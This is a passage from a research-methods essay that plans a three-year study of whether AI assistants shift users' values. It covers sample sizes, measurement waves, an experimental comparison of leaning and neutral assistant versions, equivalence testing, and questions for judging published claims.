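Researchers should measure everyone just before the switch, then after 4, 13, 26 and 52 weeks, and again after two and three years. The early waves show how fast the effect fades, and the later ones show how much remains. If a temporary effect has a half-life of four weeks, only about 1% of it is left after 26 weeks, so anything larger has either lasted or is fading much more slowly. The waves after two and three years help distinguish the two, since an effect with a half-life of a year would fall to a quarter after two years and an eighth after three.

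The switch to the neutral version has to remove the old influence completely. If the neutral version can still access stored records of the user's newly traditional opinions, it may keep agreeing with them, so researchers should clear anything the assistant stored during the first year, with the participants' consent. They should also check whether people who switched have started using another product for personal questions.

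If the effect remains after these checks, researchers still need to test the Bennington explanation, that people keep new values because they have chosen friends and surroundings that support them. They can compare the values of participants' friends and partners before the first year, at the switch and at the end. They should also record large decisions made while the assistant's lean was active, such as marrying, moving or changing jobs. A woman who chose to live near her parents because her assistant favoured family duty may keep valuing it mainly because she now sees them every day.

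## Sample size, schedule and a complete study plan

A study that follows assistant users for three years needs enough people to detect a realistic effect. The number depends mainly on the smallest effect the researchers think is worth finding, so they should decide that first.

### The smallest effect worth detecting

One way to judge an effect is to count how many people it would move past a given score. Suppose scores on a value follow a bell curve and half of users are above the midpoint. If every user's score rises by 0.05 SD, about 2 in 100 cross the midpoint. The table applies the same calculation to effects described earlier.

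| Effect | Size | People per 100 who would cross the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument about universal basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 0.034 SD | 1 |
| Studying social sciences or humanities instead of natural sciences (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer) | 0.09 SD | 4 |
| Two weeks without AI, on loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.10 SD | 4 |
| A degree, on racial prejudice (Scott) | 0.15 SD | 6 |
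| One overt conversation, measured straight afterwards (Velez and colleagues) | 0.36 SD | 14 |

The last column is only a guide. The overt conversation moved support for $1,500 a month by 21 points, which differs from the column's figure because answers to a single question may not follow a bell curve or move exactly as much as an average of three questions.

If 60 million Americans use an assistant daily, even a shift as small as 0.05 SD would move about 1.2 million of them across the midpoint. Daily use may be more common in Britain, where over half of adults reported it in a survey cited by Akbulut and colleagues.

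Almost any effect can sound important when multiplied by millions of users, though. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues ask researchers who make this argument to name what would enlarge the effect outside the study and what would shrink it. An assistant's influence might grow through repetition or spread to a user's friends. It might also shrink as users stop noticing the advice, resist it or return to their usual outlook.

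The claim that small effects add up often relies on a 1985 example by the psychologist Robert Abelson. A baseball player's skill explains only about 0.3% of the variation in the result of one turn at bat, yet it matters greatly over a season. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, show that this example is unusually favourable to the claim. Abelson defined skill as the player's long-run average, so nothing else could explain the long-run result. People's values have many other lasting causes, such as family and work, and an influence may explain no more of the differences between people after years than it did at first. To learn the effect of three years of AI use, researchers should therefore measure it after three years.

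For the plan below, 0.05 SD is a sensible target, about half the difference between studying the humanities and studying natural sciences. Aiming for 0.03 SD would take nearly three times as many people, and self-selection could easily produce a difference that small in a comparison of users with non-users.

### From an effect to a number of people

With *n* people in each of two equal groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) SD, which is how much it typically varies by chance. At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of finding one (80% *power*), the true effect *d* must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80:

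*d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), so *n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

For an effect of 0.03 SD, that is about 17,400 people per group. Halving the effect quadruples the number.

Adjusting for people's first answers reduces the required sample size. If first and later answers correlate at *r*, the adjustment removes a share *r*² of the variance, so the study needs only 1 − *r*² times as many people. Clifton, Birks and Clifton (2018), in *Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means*, give the example of a sleep apnoea trial, where a correlation of 0.7 cut the requirement from 170 people per group to 87.

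| Effect | No earlier answer | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 13,100 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 4,710 | 2,260 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 570 |

A correlation of 0.8 between value scores three years apart is optimistic. Vecchione (2022), in *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, found correlations of 0.71 to 0.78 for the four broad values, but over only about 100 days. In one of the German panels, Smallenbroek and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 to 0.72 between successive waves, and those for single values in the Dutch panel were even lower. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, collected 464 correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower correlations at longer intervals. If a team recruits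 6,300 people per group because it expects a correlation of 0.8, but the actual correlation is 0.5, it has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD.

### Checking the gain against a real trial

The trial on universal basic income shows how much earlier answers can help. The main comparison had 1,154 people in the covert arm and 1,412 in the other two arms together. Without adjustment, the standard error would be about

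√(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) ≈ 0.040 SD

Velez and colleagues report a standard error of 0.018 SD. Without covariates, it would have been 0.040 SD, so adjusting for earlier answers and other covariates removed about four fifths of the variance (1 − (0.018 / 0.040)²). Without that adjustment, the trial would have needed almost five times as many people for the same precision. Even with it, the trial had 80% power only for effects of about 0.05 SD or larger (2.80 × 0.018).

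Few studies of values will gain as much. The researchers had six earlier measures of each person's views on universal basic income, and they adjusted for trust in the platform and how much people used it. Part of the gain came from how they built the index. An average of three questions varies less than a single one, and they scored each answer by whether it favoured the side the chatbot argued, which already depended on the person's earlier position. For two other outcomes, trust in the platform and attitudes to AI, the standard error was 0.031, so adjustment removed only about 40% of the variance.

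### The number for this plan

Suppose the broad values correlate at 0.6 over three years, and two questionnaires a month apart correlate at 0.75. Giving two questionnaires at the start and two at the end, and averaging each pair, leaves

0.875 − 0.6² / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

of the original variance, where 0.875 is the variance of an average of two. With one questionnaire at each end, 0.64 would remain. The extra pair of questionnaires therefore saves more than a quarter of the sample.

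Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD requires about 2,900 people per group (6,280 × 0.46). Testing four broad values requires a stricter significance threshold of 0.05 / 4, which replaces 15.7 with 22.3 in the formula and raises the number to about 4,100 per group.

These figures count only the people who must still be answering at the end. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them (37%) answered again about a year later. In the trial on universal basic income, which paid participants regularly, 81% answered after eight weeks. If good payment and persistent contact keep 65% for three years, each group must start with about 6,400 people, or about 11,100 if only 37% stay.

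The arithmetic is approximate for several reasons:

- Clifton and colleagues point out that the factor 1 − *r*² assumes a bell-shaped joint distribution of first and later answers, with the same correlation and the same later spread in both groups. If an assistant narrows the spread of its users' values, the last condition fails.
- Weighting non-users to resemble users wastes some of them. If half count 1.5 times and half count 0.5 times, 8,000 non-users give only as much precision as 6,400.
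- If assignment changes exposure for only half of a group, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people.
- Members of the same household resemble each other, so two of them give less information than two strangers.

### The complete plan

The plan follows five groups for three years, some 37,000 people in all.

| Group | People at the start | What they do |
|---|---|---|
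| Daily users | 6,400 | Keep using their own assistant |
| Light users | 6,400 | The same; those who move to daily use provide an event study |
| Non-users | 8,000 | Carry on as before |
| Daily users who stop | 4,000 | Take personal questions elsewhere for a year, but may keep using AI for work |
| Daily users in the experiment | 12,000 | Use a version of an assistant that researchers assign |

*Recruitment.* Researchers should recruit through a standing survey panel or by post, not through the assistant. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423, and at that rate this study would need to send more than 41 million emails. The people who enrolled were more politically engaged than voters in general. About a third of each group should be under 26. Researchers should first find daily users who would accept any of the three roles, then assign the roles at random. The comparison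 between those who stop and those who continue is then a real experiment, though people willing to accept any role may not be typical users.

The experiment divides 12,000 people into three equal groups. The first group uses a version of an AI system that leans mildly toward one value, such as tradition, until month 25. The second uses the same version until month 13 and then a neutral one, and the third uses the neutral version throughout. The leaning version becomes neutral when a user is in a crisis or making a medical decision. Ideally, an AI company would run both versions of a product people already use. Researchers should explain the lean to all participants after the last questionnaire.

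*Waves.* Months count from each person's own starting date, which researchers draw at random from a six-month window.

| Month | Who answers | What they answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Everyone | The 57-item values questionnaire twice; all other outcomes once |
| 7 and 19 | Everyone | Values; recent life events |
| 12 and 13 | Everyone | Values twice, before the second experimental group switches |
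| 14 and 16 | The experiment | Values, about 4 and 13 weeks after the switch |
| 25 | Everyone | Values; issue attitudes; political identity |
| 36 and 37 | Everyone | The same as at the start |

The other outcomes are attitudes on ten issues, political identity, moral judgements and the charity task. Researchers can collect voter registration from official records. A random tenth of each group completes the main survey waves in front of an interviewer.

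*Exposure records.* The companies run the researchers' scoring program on consenting participants' conversations and return monthly counts and average leans. As a check, at least 2,000 people also donate their full conversation histories. The researchers run the same test prompts on every major assistant each month. Non-users report how often they read AI summaries and whether someone else consults an assistant for them.

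*Household members.* Researchers invite participants' partners or housemates to complete the values questionnaire at months 0, 13 and 37. If 2,000 of them live with users of leaning versions, 2,000 live with users of neutral versions, and a quarter drop out by month 13, the study could detect a spillover of about 0.08 SD. That is larger than the direct effect the study is designed to detect, so this part would mainly put an upper limit on the size of any spillover.

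The researchers publicly register their main tests before collecting any outcome data. In the experiment, the main test is the difference at month 13 on the one value that the version favours, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. In the panel, it is the difference in change between daily users and non-users on each of the four broad values. Because of Lord's paradox, the researchers should register and report both the comparison of changes and the analysis that adjusts for first answers.

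Running four tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons. In Holm's method, researchers compare the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass. The third fails because it exceeds 0.05 / 2, although it would have been significant as a single test. For the many secondary outcomes, it is usually enough to use a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

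Plans also change during a study. Velez and colleagues list six departures from their plan, including a different comparison group for the weekly surveys, and report the planned comparison alongside the new one. A three-year study will have more departures, and readers can judge them only if the researchers list them in the same way.

### What to keep on a smaller budget

The trial on universal basic income paid participants $10 each for the final survey. At that rate, the nine questionnaires that everyone answers would cost about $3.3 million if nobody dropped out, not counting staff, software or subscriptions.

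With a tenth of the money, the study should be a one-year experiment with two versions of the assistant and about 1,850 people in each group. If a quarter drop out, it could still detect an effect of about 0.07 SD. Shrinking every group in the full plan to a tenth would instead raise the smallest detectable effect from 0.05 to about 0.16 SD. The smaller study should keep the paired questionnaires, the exposure records, the supervised interviews and one follow-up six months after the lean ends. It can drop the non-users, the household members, the group that stops and most of the secondary outcomes. As a result, it could show whether different answers lead to different values, but not whether using any assistant changes values.

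The cheapest useful study would add questions to an existing panel. The Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues analysed measured people's values seven times before ChatGPT existed. Such a panel could ask its members when they began using AI assistants and invite them to donate their chat histories. It would then have years of data from before adoption, which no new study can collect. With about 800 users and 800 non-users, the study could detect only effects above roughly 0.11 SD.

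### What each pattern of results would justify

Agreeing on interpretations in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. In the table, "no difference" means the study has ruled out effects of 0.05 SD or more, unless the row states otherwise.

| Result | What researchers could say |
|---|---|
| Daily users and non-users differ at the start, but the gap does not change | The groups already differed. Assistants may have influenced users before the study, but there is no sign that they did so during it. |
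| Daily users change more than light users and non-users, but people who stop change just as much as those who carry on | Something that goes with daily use predicts change. A year of personal conversations with an assistant is probably not the cause. |
| People who stop change less than those who carry on, but the leaning and neutral versions do not differ | Bringing personal questions to an assistant changes values, and this lean does not explain it. The advice people sought elsewhere may be part of the reason. |
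| The leaning version shifts values, and the shift disappears after the switch | What an assistant says can influence values while it keeps saying it. |
| The leaning version shifts values, and the shift remains two years after the switch | What an assistant says can change values for at least two years. |
| Users move toward the assistant's position online but not in supervised interviews | Assistants probably answered some of the questionnaires. |
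| Averages stay the same, but the spread narrows more among daily users than among comparable non-users | Users became more alike. The cause is uncertain unless the experiment shows the same pattern. |
| No test is significant, but effects above 0.05 SD remain possible | The study cannot tell. |

The second and third rows show why the plan needs a group that stops as well as two versions of an assistant.

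### Reporting a null result as an upper bound

A finding of "no significant effect" can come from a precise study of a tiny effect or from a small study that could have missed a large one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends testing whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Researchers choose limits in advance, here −0.05 and 0.05 SD, and check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between them. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

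Suppose daily users' attachment to tradition rises by 0.01 SD more than that of comparable non-users. If 65% of each group stays in the study, the standard error in this plan is about 0.015, and the 90% interval runs from −0.015 to 0.035. The researchers can report that any average difference over the three years was smaller than 0.05 SD. With a standard error of 0.04, the same estimate would have an interval from −0.06 to 0.08, and the result would be inconclusive. Ruling out an effect takes slightly more people than detecting one of the same size, about 17.1 / *d*² per group instead of 15.7 / *d*².

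Many published null results would fail an equivalence test. Fitzgerald's *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reanalysed the estimates behind 135 null claims in 81 articles from leading journals. For the average claim, between 36% and 63% of the supporting estimates failed even lenient equivalence tests.

A bound is easier to understand in numbers of people. Baum and colleagues restated theirs as about 22 extra Democrats in each entering class. Researchers also need to state whom a bound covers. In the trial on universal basic income, the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.069 SD for everyone assigned to the covert arm, but 0.136 SD for people who heard the argument because of their assignment. In the tradition example, people under 26 make up a third of the sample, so the same estimate for them would have an interval reaching 0.053 SD. The study would have ruled out a shift of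 0.05 SD for users as a whole but not for those under 26.

### Questions to ask of a published claim

These questions apply to any report that AI has changed people's values, including a newspaper's summary of one.

- *Did the researchers measure values?* The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* measured judgements of particular events, not broad values.
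- *How long did the change last?* "Lasting" in that title means two weeks.
- *What would have happened without the AI?* Look for a comparison group of similar people with similar first answers, and check whether chance decided who was in which group.
- *When did the exposure begin?* If participants had used assistants for years before the first questionnaire, the study may have missed most of the influence.
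- *Do the researchers know what the AI said?* Hours of use are a poor substitute.
- *Which came first?* Zhang and colleagues linked sustained use of AI companions to lower well-being, mainly through less time with other people. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots.
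- *Who left?* In that study 63% of participants did not return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but a correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.
- *Who wrote the answers?* Daily users may have asked their assistant to help with the survey.
- *How many outcomes did the researchers test, and which did they name in advance?* One significant result out of 25 is about what chance would produce.
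- *How large is the effect, and how uncertain?* An article that gives only a p-value has not answered this. If it reports no effect, ask for the largest effect that the data leave possible.
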